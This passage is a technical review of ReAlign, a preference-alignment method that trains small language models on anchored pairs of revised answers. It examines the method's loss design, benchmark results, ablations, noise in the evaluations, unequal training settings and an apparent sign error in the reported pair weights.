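| Rank 10 | 9 over 11 | 0.25 | 5 over 15 | 1.34 |
| Rank 15 | 14 over 16 | 0.30 | 10 over 20 | 1.93 |

The main text's version fits the stated aim of small improvements, but many of its pairs would be near-ties, which a reward model often ranks in the wrong order. The appendix's version has clearer gaps. It also trains the reviser to leave the rank 5 answer unchanged, which should discourage needless revision. Chen and colleagues describe the pairs elsewhere as "quantile-ranked", so they may have used the appendix's version, but the paper is unclear on this.

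In both versions, the improvements are small in reward but not necessarily in wording. The answers at ranks 9 and 10 may come from different models and share little text. Neither stage rewards the reviser for keeping the draft's text or for writing text to which the policy assigns high probability, as Wang and colleagues' rewriter was rewarded for doing. The reviser is also trained only on drafts by strong models, then has to revise drafts by models with one to three billion parameters. The design therefore doesn't guarantee that the revisions will be close to the policy's own answers, so that closeness needs to be measured.

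### From one prompt to two pairs

The policy has its own SFT stage on 30% of the prompts, about 19,000. The targets are either the top-ranked strong answers or the reviser's revisions. This warm-up already moves the policy towards the stronger models, and DPO uses a frozen copy of the resulting policy as its reference model.

The policy samples five answers to each of the other 45,000 or so prompts, and the reviser rewrites each answer once. ArmoRM scores all ten answers. Suppose the prompt is "Why do onions make people cry?" The strong models' 20 answers to it have already supplied three training pairs for the reviser. The policy writes the five drafts below. The drafts and scores are invented.

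| Draft by the policy | Score | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|
| A: Cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates the eyes | 0.140 | 0.155 |
| B: Onion juice sprays into the eyes | 0.118 | 0.149 |
| C: The onion releases chlorine gas | 0.125 | 0.162 |
| D: Onions have a strong smell | 0.110 | 0.143 |
| E: Chill the onion before cutting it | 0.121 | 0.147 |

Draft A scores highest among the policy's own answers and draft D lowest, so they form the direct pair, with only the prompt as input. Draft C's revision, which now correctly describes a sulphur compound, is the best of the revisions, and draft D's is the worst. These two revisions form the anchored pair, whose input is the prompt plus draft A, the policy's best answer.

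With $P$ for the policy's answers and $R$ for the reviser's, the loss for each prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell\big(y^P_w\succ y^P_l\mid x\big)+\ell\big(y^R_w\succ y^R_l\mid x,\,y^P_w\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO or SimPO loss. The two terms have equal weight. Under DPO, each starts at 0.693, for a total of 1.386. Suppose that later in training draft A's log-probability has risen by 3 and draft D's has fallen by 5, both given the prompt alone. Given the prompt and draft A, the revision of C has gained 6 and the revision of D has lost 10. Chen and colleagues use $\beta=0.01$, so the direct term is $-\log\sigma(0.08)\approx0.654$, the anchored term is $-\log\sigma(0.16)\approx0.616$, and the total is 1.270.

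Draft A is a fixed input in the anchored term, so that term doesn't directly change the draft's probability, but the direct term raises it. Each prompt also supplies two comparisons, twice as many as in ordinary on-policy or off-policy DPO with one pair per prompt.

### What the anchored pair compares

The reviser wrote both answers in the anchored pair, so both are off-policy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since it makes ReAlign hard to combine with online methods such as PPO. It may also matter that the rejected answer is off-policy, because Zhou and colleagues' weighting experiments suggested that being on-policy is more important for the rejected answer than for the chosen one.

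Having the draft in the input can still make both revisions fairly probable, but at most one of them can be a revision of that draft, because the reviser rewrites each draft only once and the pair needs two different revisions. If a revision's rank were unrelated to its draft's rank, 60% of anchored pairs would contain no revision of the draft in the input, as in the onion example. In practice, the best draft may lead to the best revision more often than it would by chance. The policy's five drafts probably also share some content and phrasing, so the draft in the input can help to predict a revision of another one. But the policy can copy less from it than the phrase "revise its own responses" suggests.

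The pair compares two revisions with each other, not with the draft. In the example, the rejected revision scores slightly higher than the draft in the input (0.143 against 0.140), yet training makes that revision less likely relative to the chosen one. The anchored loss also doesn't directly discourage the policy from copying the draft unchanged. SRPO's revision loss does, because it trains the policy to prefer the chosen answer over the draft. *ARIES* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds nearly the same revision loss as SRPO's to ordinary DPO, which makes it the method most similar to ReAlign.

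The same reviser wrote both revisions, though, so they probably differ less in style than a strong model's answer and a weak policy's draft. This leaves the policy fewer irrelevant differences to learn. However, the anchored pair contains less information about the policy's own faults, because it uses the best of the policy's five drafts. The worst draft appears only in the direct pair.

### Does learning to revise improve the first answer?

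The anchored pair trains the model on a prompt with a draft, but users normally give the finished model only a prompt. Chen and colleagues' argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that learning to choose better revisions also improves answers written without a draft. Any such improvement has to come through parameters that the two tasks share, because if the model stored a separate table of probabilities for every input, the anchored pairs would have no effect on its direct answers.

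Other methods avoid relying on this transfer by training on the improved answer with only the original prompt as input. Examples are Song and colleagues' method and Experiential Reinforcement Learning, which *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes. ReAlign could train on its revisions in the same way, but they may be much less probable without the draft. Conditioning on the draft is meant to make the pairs learnable, but it also makes ReAlign depend on the transfer.

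There is good evidence that such transfer can happen. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to complete solutions to hard maths problems, given a correct beginning. Training only on problems with these beginnings also raised accuracy on the same problems without them. This took longer when all the beginnings were very long, because the training inputs then differed more from the problem alone.

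The context also had to be relevant. In one test, the model practised one problem while its input also included a related problem and its solution. Afterwards, it solved the practised problem at least once in four attempts 63% of the time, and the related one 60% of the time. Practising the first problem without this context raised the figure for that problem only to 18%. Including an unrelated problem gave no such benefit. ReAlign meets this condition because the draft and the revisions answer the same prompt.

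However, Setlur and colleagues' method nearly reverses ReAlign's. It puts off-policy text in the input and trains on what the policy writes next, while ReAlign puts the policy's text in the input and trains on off-policy revisions. Their results therefore show that a skill can carry over between inputs, but not that it does so when another model wrote the training answers.

*POPE* (2026), which uses partial human solutions in a similar way, suggests how the skill might carry over. The partial solution leads the model to a point from which it can succeed, and training teaches it to continue from there. Later, the model only has to reach a similar point without help. Reasoning models often backtrack and restart within one long answer, so they have many chances to do this. This explanation fits ReAlign less well, because an ordinary chat answer doesn't usually begin with a complete draft. More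 likely, the skill carries over because both tasks use the same internal features for what makes an answer good, such as accuracy or completeness. Choi and colleagues make a related suggestion, that the rules for improving an answer are easier to learn than the best answer itself.

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) reports that training small models to reflect on their failures also improved their first attempts. When a model failed a task, it wrote a reflection and tried again. If it then succeeded, training rewarded only the tokens of the reflection. Qwen2 1.5B's first-attempt accuracy at calling software functions rose from 32.6% to 48.6%, and Llama 3.2 3B's first-attempt accuracy at an arithmetic puzzle rose from 2.1% to 8.8%. Some of this may be familiarity with the tasks, since the training and test problems were of the same kinds. Bensal and colleagues also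 tried Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest policy in the ReAlign experiments, but did not report its results because its ability to answer and reflect was too limited.

Transfer from revision to first answers can also fail. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) trained models to answer questions about videos and then re-examine their answers. With a reward for the final answer, re-examination improved but the accuracy of first answers stayed flat, partly because the chance to revise weakens the incentive to get the first answer right. If re-examination corrects 60% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, a right first answer raises the chance of a right final answer only from 60% to 90%. ReAlign has no such reward, so it avoids this problem. But *Confident First, Reflective Second* also found that updates for re-examination can oppose those that improve the first answer, which could happen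 in any model that shares parameters between the two tasks.

Zeng and colleagues' results are the most relevant because they come from preference training on general instructions. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B trained on a fixed dataset, comparing its direct answers with its answers after three rounds of revision.

| Training | Direct answer | After revision |
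|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| SFT with revision examples | 15.9 | 20.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Both stages with revision training | 19.1 | 28.8 |

Revision training added 10.5 points to revised answers but only 1.2 to direct ones, and with 805 prompts the 1.2-point gain could be due to chance. In later rounds, Zeng and colleagues turned the model's improved answers into new preference pairs, which trained both direct answering and revision. After two such rounds with a reward model, the direct win rate reached 45.0%, compared with 34.1% for iterative DPO. Direct answers improved more when the model also trained on the improved answers as responses to the prompt alone.

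Dropping the DPO loss for direct answers from this procedure lowered the direct win rate by 6.7 points, so learning to revise did not replace training on direct answers. ReAlign protects against this drop by keeping a direct pair for every prompt, but a good result for the full method therefore isn't evidence that learning to revise improves direct answers. The ablation with only anchored pairs is more informative. Its policy did about as well as one trained on the reviser's answers without a draft, which suggests that much of what it learned from revising carried over to direct answers, although the SFT warm-up also contributed to its score.

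## What the DPO and SimPO experiments with ReAlign found

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard give a model a prompt without a draft, so they measure the direct answers that ReAlign has to improve. Chen and colleagues used both benchmarks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, to compare ReAlign with on-policy and off-policy training on three small policies. They also tested SFT on the top-ranked strong answers, WPO (which gives less weight to pairs the policy is unlikely to write) and SimpleMix (which takes half its pairs from each source). The table shows length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and style-controlled win rates for Arena-Hard.

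| Training | Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.2 3B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 3B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3.2 1B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.2 1B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.59 | 20.4 | 20.89 | 22.8 | 12.28 | 7.9 |
| WPO | 49.78 | 19.3 | 39.19 | 35.0 | 21.72 | 6.0 |
| SimpleMix | 45.72 | 26.5 | 33.57 | 34.7 | 20.14 | 7.3 |
| DPO, on-policy | 33.23 | 22.9 | 24.81 | 38.2 | 15.95 | 7.0 |
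| DPO, off-policy | 45.67 | 23.1 | 37.72 | 35.3 | 20.36 | 7.5 |
| DPO, ReAlign | 50.17 | 28.5 | 44.04 | 35.5 | 25.36 | 9.3 |
| SimPO, on-policy | 31.00 | 20.2 | 28.26 | 36.5 | 18.61 | 7.2 |
| SimPO, off-policy | 43.88 | 16.1 | 37.81 | 30.6 | 17.55 | 7.4 |
| SimPO, ReAlign | 47.50 | 26.3 | 45.30 | 36.6 | 25.53 | 8.9 |

ReAlign had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score for each policy. ReAlign with DPO beat off-policy DPO by 4.5 to 6.3 points, and ReAlign with SimPO beat off-policy SimPO by 3.6 to 8.0. On Arena-Hard, ReAlign came first for both Llama models but not for Qwen. WPO almost matched ReAlign's AlpacaEval 2 score on Llama-3.2-3B and had a higher raw win rate (52.99% against 51.26%), but it did worse than SFT on Arena-Hard.

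### Which leads are larger than the noise

Meng and colleagues reported standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.4 points for AlpacaEval 2 win rates between 20% and 45%. If the errors of two models are independent, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of nearly two points. ReAlign's lead of 0.39 points over WPO is therefore far too small to show that it is the better method. A lead of five points on one model is suggestive, but ReAlign's lead in all six comparisons with off-policy training is stronger evidence.

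Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, calculated how many prompts such benchmarks need. Suppose two models get different verdicts against the baseline on 54% of prompts, and one of them does better on 55% of those, a lead of about five points at most. Detecting that lead 80% of the time takes 930 to 1,143 prompts, depending on the statistical test, which is more than the 805 in AlpacaEval 2 or the 500 in Arena-Hard.

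Arena-Hard is especially uninformative about the 1B policy, which loses more than 90% of its comparisons however it is trained. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, using o3 as the baseline, that most prompts can't distinguish the tested models when the baseline wins nearly every time. Meng and colleagues reported 95% intervals of about one point either side for Arena-Hard scores near 7%, so ReAlign's score of 9.3, against 7.9 for SFT, is weak evidence of a gain.

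### Qwen and the missing warm-up

For Qwen, on-policy DPO scored 38.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 35.5 for ReAlign with DPO and 36.6 for ReAlign with SimPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that on-policy training works better once a policy is capable enough, and that pretraining may have made Qwen capable enough. The Arena-Hard result would fit Li and Khashabi's finding that on-policy data helped most with coding and maths, since the benchmark is mostly technical.

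The SFT warm-up may be another reason. The off-policy and ReAlign runs began with SFT on 30% of the prompts, but the paper describes no such stage for the on-policy runs. Qwen scored 22.8 on Arena-Hard after SFT on all the prompts. If it scored higher than that before training, the on-policy runs started from a better model. This is a guess, because the paper gives no Arena-Hard score for the original Qwen.

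The lack of a warm-up probably lowered on-policy training's win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SFT on all the prompts raised Llama-3.2-3B's length-controlled win rate from 20.00% to 27.59%, so some of the 17-point gap between ReAlign and on-policy DPO may come from the warm-up. Chen and colleagues also ran on-policy DPO after a warm-up, but they show its win rates only as the size and colour of bubbles in a chart.

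### Why off-policy SimPO scored so differently on raw win rate

Off-policy SimPO gave Llama-3.2-3B a length-controlled win rate of 43.88% but a raw win rate of 30.38%. The trained model's answers averaged 1,423 characters, about 30% fewer than the baseline's 2,049. The 13.5-point difference is normal for answers this short. In the results of Dubois and colleagues, length control added 9 to 15 points to the scores of several models whose answers averaged about 1,400 characters.

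| Policy | Length-controlled, on-policy | Length-controlled, off-policy | Raw, on-policy | Raw, off-policy | Characters, on-policy | Characters, off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.00 | 43.88 | 32.16 | 30.38 | 2,025 | 1,423 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.26 | 37.81 | 31.27 | 27.99 | 2,138 | 1,552 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.61 | 17.55 | 15.04 | 12.84 | 1,696 | 1,567 |

With SimPO, off-policy data did better on the 3B models only after the correction. On-policy data had the higher raw win rate for all three policies, and for the 1B policy it also had the higher corrected win rate. With DPO, off-policy data did better on both measures every time. The DPO runs therefore give good support to the view that small models learn more from stronger models' answers, but the SimPO runs give much less.

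Length isn't the whole problem, either. On Arena-Hard with style control, which adjusts for length, off-policy SimPO still scored only 16.1 on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 20.4 for SFT. Perhaps the SimPO model's answers to difficult technical prompts left out things the user needed.

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, propose a reason for the short answers. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found that the average log-probability per token was higher for longer answers. They argue that because SimPO compares these averages, a model can lower a rejected answer's score by learning to end it early, without learning what is wrong with it. They expect this to be worst when answer lengths vary a lot, which is common in off-policy data. When they penalised early endings, a Mistral model wrote longer answers, and a moderate penalty raised its win rates.

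The argument is incomplete, because training can't shorten the rejected answers in a fixed dataset. It can only change how likely the model is to end its own answers at a given point. SimPO also doesn't always produce short answers from off-policy pairs. When Meng and colleagues used off-policy UltraFeedback pairs, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,477 on Mistral 7B, and 1,795 compared with 1,585 on Llama 3 8B. The new strong-model answers, the reward model's labels or the larger constants ($\beta=10$ and $\gamma=3$) may have contributed to the short answers in ReAlign's experiments.

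### A different judge and a smaller reviser

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge some of the Llama-3.2-3B models on AlpacaEval 2. The average answer lengths match those in the main results, so GPT-4o apparently judged the same answers.

| Training | Length-controlled, GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled, GPT-4o | Raw, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, off-policy | 43.88 | 29.16 | 19.50 |
| DPO, off-policy | 45.67 | 33.51 | 33.94 |
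| WPO | 49.78 | 35.56 | 37.70 |
| SimpleMix | 45.72 | 35.74 | 38.43 |
| ReAlign with DPO, 8B reviser | 50.17 | 36.08 | 36.41 |
| ReAlign with DPO, 3B reviser | – | 35.93 | 38.41 |

GPT-4o scored every model lower, but by different amounts. SimpleMix lost 10 points and ReAlign lost 14, which cut ReAlign's lead from 4.45 points to 0.34. ReAlign's lead over off-policy DPO fell from 4.50 points to 2.57. SimpleMix and WPO both had higher raw win rates than ReAlign with the 8B reviser.

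A lead of 0.34 could disappear if the same judge scored the answers again. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts three times, with identical instructions and no deliberate randomness. The scores were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, and on average, 21.2% of individual outcomes changed between runs. In an earlier experiment, replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude lowered the score by about four points.

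On this evidence, ReAlign is probably better than off-policy DPO for Llama-3.2-3B, but it may be no better than SimpleMix or WPO. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, ReAlign had larger leads over those two methods on the Qwen and 1B models, but GPT-4o wasn't used to judge those models. Yuan and colleagues still used GPT-4 Turbo for both benchmarks in 2026, so this judge's biases affect many comparisons of preference methods.

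The same test included a 3B reviser that started from the same checkpoint as the policy. It did about as well as the 8B reviser, with a slightly lower length-controlled win rate and a raw win rate two points higher. ReAlign therefore doesn't seem to need a reviser larger than the policy. It still depends on larger models, because the reviser learns from answers by models with at least 27 billion parameters.

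### Reviser text, anchoring and on-policy pairs

ReAlign differs from off-policy DPO in three ways: the reviser writes the off-policy answers, the input includes a draft, and the policy also trains on pairs of its own answers. Chen and colleagues tested combinations of these differences on Llama-3.2-3B with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with raw win rates in brackets.

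| Off-policy pairs | Without on-policy pairs | With on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.00 (23.28) | 33.23 (32.86) |
| Strong models, direct | 45.67 (47.09) | 44.65 (50.74) |
| Strong models, anchored | – | 45.53 (46.45) |
| Reviser, direct | 48.00 (47.82) | 47.67 (48.08) |
| Reviser, anchored | 47.57 (48.07) | 50.17 (51.26) |

The reviser's answers gave better length-controlled results than the strong models' answers in every comparison. The gain was 2.33 points with direct pairs alone, 3.02 with on-policy pairs added, and 4.64 when the off-policy pairs were also anchored.

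Anchoring did not help by itself. The anchored reviser pairs scored 47.57 and the direct ones 48.00, so the small policy learned just as well from the reviser's answers without a draft in the input. This fits poorly with the claim that a small policy needs a draft to learn well from off-policy answers. When the training data also included on-policy pairs, anchoring added 2.50 points with reviser text and 0.88 with strong-model text.

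Anchoring may instead make it easier to combine on-policy and off-policy pairs. Adding on-policy pairs slightly lowered the score when the off-policy pairs were direct, but raised it by 2.60 points when the reviser's pairs were anchored. With direct pairs, both sources train the policy's answers to the same input, and they may favour different answers. Anchored pairs include a draft in the input, which lets the policy partly separate revising from answering. This explanation rests on differences of about 2.5 points on a single model, which are not much larger than the noise.

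Like ReAlign, the hybrid of on-policy pairs and direct strong-model pairs has two pairs per prompt, but it scored only 44.65, so the extra pairs alone don't explain ReAlign's lead over off-policy DPO. ReAlign scored 5.52 points higher than this hybrid. The reviser's text accounts for 3.0 to 4.6 of those points and anchoring for 0.9 to 2.5, depending on which change is made first. By raw win rate, though, ReAlign led the hybrid by only 0.52 points.

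Chen and colleagues also combined direct and anchored reviser pairs without any on-policy data. The length-controlled win rate was 46.06%, which they attribute to the lack of supervision from the policy's own answers. The raw win rate, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, was 53.72%, the highest in the ablation. The score fell only after the length correction, probably because the answers were long.

The advantage of reviser text may come from its being closer to what the policy would write, or from its higher quality. The two answers in a reviser pair may also differ less in style, because one model wrote both. A useful control would be an 8B model with the same training as the reviser but no draft in its input. If its answers worked equally well, revision would not explain the gain.

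### Training only on revision, and revising at test time

In an early test, Chen and colleagues trained each policy with DPO on anchored pairs alone and measured its direct answers on AlpacaEval 2. Win rates rose by 38.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 28.6 for Qwen2.5-3B and 29.2 for Llama-3.2-1B. ArmoRM, the reward model used to label the training pairs, also determined these wins, so the test favours any trait that ArmoRM scores highly.

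GPT-4 Turbo's judgements in the ablation are more trustworthy. Anchored pairs alone raised Llama-3.2-3B's raw win rate from 23.28% to 48.07%. The SFT warm-up can't explain most of this gain, since SFT on all the prompts reached only 27.09%. Training the model to choose between revisions therefore seems to improve its direct answers a great deal, at least on this model.

Chen and colleagues also had the trained policies revise their own answers once. They used ArmoRM to compare the revised answers with those from the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

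| Policy | SFT, first answer | SFT, revised | ReAlign, first answer | ReAlign, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.0 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8 | 66.2 | 74.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.6 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 56.0 |

Revision helped the SFT models a lot but barely helped the ReAlign models. On Llama-3.2-3B, one revision brought the SFT model within three points of ReAlign, but the model had to write every answer twice. The SFT models' gains are surprisingly large, given that revision made the plain SFT model worse in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. The SFT models' average answer lengths also differ from those in the main results, by about 200 characters for the 1B policy, so these may be different SFT models.

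The paper's explanation is that ReAlign's first answers are already close to the best the policy can write. Alternatively, the policies may never have learned to improve a good draft, because the anchored pairs compare two revisions with each other, not with the draft.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the policies could still revise by giving them answers from eight other models, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to GPT-4o. ArmoRM's scores rose most for the answers that started lowest. But a policy that ignored the draft and wrote a new answer would produce the same pattern, since almost any new answer improves on a bad one. Comparing the revisions with fresh answers to the same prompts would have shown whether the policies were using the drafts.

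### Effects on knowledge and reasoning

Eight further benchmarks tested whether the training had damaged other abilities. They cover general knowledge, common sense, school maths (GSM8K), reasoning, graduate-level science and truthfulness. The table gives the average over all eight and the GSM8K score.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B, average | GSM8K | Qwen2.5 3B, average | GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B, average | GSM8K |
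|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.98 | 74.37 | 56.06 | 77.10 | 42.46 | 42.91 |
| DPO, on-policy | 53.46 | 75.89 | 56.41 | 81.05 | 42.14 | 42.46 |
| DPO, off-policy | 52.99 | 74.22 | 56.38 | 79.38 | 41.76 | 42.76 |
| DPO, ReAlign | 53.88 | 75.36 | 56.86 | 79.68 | 42.18 | 41.32 |
| SimPO, on-policy | 54.78 | 77.03 | 57.42 | 81.27 | 42.80 | 40.26 |
| SimPO, off-policy | 54.49 | 67.17 | 56.04 | 72.10 | 42.06 | 41.09 |
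| SimPO, ReAlign | 53.33 | 73.09 | 56.76 | 77.79 | 41.35 | 39.95 |

On-policy SimPO had the highest average for all three policies, though the differences are small. ReAlign did slightly better than SFT on the 3B models and slightly worse on the 1B model, where ReAlign with SimPO had the lowest average of any method. The paper doesn't report the original models' scores on these benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much each policy gained or lost.

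Off-policy SimPO lowered GSM8K accuracy on both 3B models, by 7.2 points for Llama and 5.0 for Qwen relative to SFT. Llama's average score does not reflect this drop because its TruthfulQA score was 54.81, almost ten points above that of any other method. Without TruthfulQA, its average would be slightly below the SFT model's.

A high learning rate can cause such losses. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO, its GSM8K score fell from 78.5% to 77.0% at a rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, but to 57.4% at $10^{-6}$. Off-policy SimPO on Llama-3.2-3B used the lower rate and still lost accuracy, so something else also contributed. The short answers are a plausible cause, since GSM8K relies on written-out reasoning. On each 3B model, ReAlign with SimPO used the same learning rate as off-policy SimPO but stayed within 1.3 points of SFT, so its mix of pairs seems to have avoided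 most of the loss.

### Unequal training settings

The learning rate also affects chat scores. In the same experiment by Meng and colleagues, raising it from $4\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ increased the length-controlled win rate from 38.8% to 53.7%, a gain three times ReAlign's typical lead. Chen and colleagues used different learning rates and batch sizes for different methods. The update counts in the table are estimates based on about 45,000 prompts, with each pair counted as one training example.

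| Loss and policy | Off-policy: updates, learning rate | ReAlign: updates, learning rate | ReAlign's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama 3.2 3B | 700, $5\times10^{-7}$ | 700, $5\times10^{-7}$ | 4.50 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5 3B | 350, $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1,400, $10^{-6}$ | 6.32 |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 1B | 350, $5\times10^{-7}$ | 2,800, $10^{-6}$ | 5.00 |
| SimPO, Llama 3.2 3B | 700, $5\times10^{-7}$ | 700, $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3.62 |
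| SimPO, Qwen2.5 3B | 350, $10^{-6}$ | 700, $10^{-6}$ | 7.49 |
| SimPO, Llama 3.2 1B | 350, $10^{-6}$ | 700, $10^{-6}$ | 7.98 |

The DPO and SimPO comparisons on Llama-3.2-3B are the best matched, with the same learning rate and about the same number of updates. They also show ReAlign's two smallest leads, and the DPO lead shrank to 2.57 points under GPT-4o. For DPO on the 1B policy, ReAlign made eight times as many updates at twice the learning rate, so its five-point lead is weak evidence about the effect of revision. The SimPO comparisons on Qwen and the 1B policy are better matched. They use the same batch size and learning rate, and ReAlign makes more updates only because it has more pairs. Different settings can be fair if both methods are tuned equally thoroughly, but the paper doesn't describe such tuning.

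The experiments used ArmoRM to choose every preference pair, including those that trained the reviser, and the choice of reward model can matter as much as the method. When Meng and colleagues relabelled Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers with ArmoRM instead of the weaker PairRM, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2% and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%, though they also changed SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$. With a different reward model, ReAlign's lead could be larger or smaller.

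All the training prompts came from UltraFeedback. The paper reports no repeat runs, so the variation in scores between random seeds is unknown. It also has no ReAlign results for policies above 3B parameters. Chen and colleagues found that on-policy training helped more as they moved from 1B to 3B and 8B policies, so a larger policy may have less to gain from a reviser.

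## Whether the revision task makes training more stable

ReAlign's pairs could raise scores because the model learns more from them, even if training is no more stable. Chen and colleagues give three other pieces of evidence for stability: the log-probability margins of the pairs, the loss curves, and the weights of the pairs after training. All three come from DPO runs, so they don't show whether SimPO training is also more stable.

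### The margins

Chen and colleagues computed each method's margins under that method's reference model. For revision pairs, the input also included the policy's draft. The last column below is an estimate that assumes the margins are normally distributed.

| Pairs | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Rejected answer more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy, from strong models | −81.7 | 254.7 | 63% |
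| On-policy | 8.0 | 99.8 | 47% |
| Revision | 19.2 | 135.1 | 44% |

Revision pairs are much closer to on-policy pairs than to off-policy ones. Their margins average fairly close to zero and have about half the spread of the off-policy margins. Chen and colleagues argue that off-policy pairs dominate the gradient, at the expense of the on-policy signal, because their margins are large and negative. But under DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, whatever its margin.

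Length also affects the margins. If both answers average a log-probability of −0.6 per token under the policy and the chosen one is 136 tokens longer, the margin is about −82 from length alone. Answers from four different strong models probably vary more in length than five samples from one policy, which alone would widen the spread of margins. Per-token margins would show how much of the difference remains after accounting for length.

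Even then, the cause would be unclear, because revision pairs differ from the off-policy pairs in both their text and their input. The paper doesn't report margins for reviser answers without a draft or for strong-model answers with one. A small margin also doesn't show that the policy would write either answer.

Large negative margins can also make DPO stop training on a pair too early (premature satisfaction), but this is probably a mild problem here. When the margin rises from −80 to −20, as in the earlier example, the pair's weight falls to 0.0025 with $\beta=0.1$, but only to 0.35 with the $\beta=0.01$ that Chen and colleagues used.

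### What a slowly falling loss means

Chen and colleagues plotted the loss separately for on-policy and off-policy pairs, comparing ReAlign with the hybrid, which combines on-policy pairs with direct pairs of strong-model answers. On all three policies, the on-policy loss fell faster with ReAlign than with the hybrid, while the off-policy loss fell more slowly. They conclude that revision pairs interfere less with on-policy learning, and that the loss on revision pairs falls gradually because these pairs stay close to the policy's distribution.

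The faster on-policy fall is the better evidence, since one would expect it if direct strong-model pairs were pulling the policy in a conflicting direction. But the paper doesn't list the hybrid's batch size or learning rate. For the 1B policy, ReAlign used a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while SimpleMix, the closest method with listed settings, used 128 and $5\times10^{-7}$. If the hybrid shared SimpleMix's settings, ReAlign's on-policy loss would fall faster per pass from those differences alone.

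The slow fall of the revision loss is harder to interpret. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, a slow fall was a sign of difficulty. The paper divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the rating gap between the two answers and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. In the group with the smallest gaps, the loss fell most slowly, the implicit rewards separated least, and AlpacaEval 2 scores were lowest.

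Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that models learned preference pairs in a similar order across runs with different seeds and training subsets. Leaving out the hardest pairs to learn improved the results of four models. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, so wrong labels were probably not the main cause. Smaller models could handle fewer hard pairs. A 3B model performed best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and a 14B model when trained on the easiest 81%.

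Revision pairs could well be hard in this sense. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 20 strong-model answers differ by 3.7 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.3 for five revisions. The reviser also tries to improve every draft, which may bring the five scores closer together. Hard pairs may still be useful, since training on revision pairs alone gave good win rates in the ablation.

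A more favourable explanation is that the draft makes many tokens in both revisions predictable, and predictable tokens have small gradients. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves an upper limit on the size of a prompt's DPO gradient, and this limit shrinks as the preferences between its answers approach a tie. The theorem covers answers from the current policy, so it applies only loosely to revisions. Either effect would make the updates small, but the loss curve alone isn't enough to tell small updates from large ones that cancel out.

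### The sign problem in the pair weights

For the third piece of evidence, Chen and colleagues took each finished policy and computed a value $\lambda$ for every training pair. With $D_\pi$ for the policy's margin and $D_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, they define it as

$$\lambda=\sigma\big(\beta(D_{\text{ref}}-D_\pi)\big)$$

The pair weight in DPO's gradient starts at 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it is higher when the implicit rewards rank the two answers in the wrong order.

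The paper reports a mean $\lambda$ of 0.756 for the 1B policy on ReAlign's on-policy pairs. Since $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$, the DPO loss for a pair can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(D_\pi-D_{\text{ref}})\big)=-\log(1-\lambda)$$

At $\lambda=0.756$, the loss is $-\log 0.244\approx1.41$, about twice its starting value of 0.693. The loss is convex in $\lambda$, so if the mean of $\lambda$ is 0.756, the average loss is at least 1.41. For a pair to reach that loss with $\beta=0.01$, its margin would have to fall by about 113 during training, which means the policy would have learned to prefer the rejected answer.

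The loss curves show the opposite, falling from near 0.7 towards 0.4 for the 1B policy. The conflict isn't limited to that policy, because all 18 reported means are above 0.5. Taken literally, these means would mean that every run of ReAlign, the hybrid and plain DPO made the policy worse at ranking its own training pairs.

The plotted quantity is therefore probably $1-\lambda$, the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the recorded preference. A value of 0.756 then implies an average loss of at least 0.28, which is compatible with the curves. One figure caption also fits this reading, because it describes higher values as more confident agreement with the preferences. However, the appendix contradicts the caption by treating higher values as larger gradient steps.

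If the plotted values are $1-\lambda$, the actual mean weights are as follows.

| Policy | ReAlign, on-policy | ReAlign, revision | Hybrid, on-policy | Hybrid, strong-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
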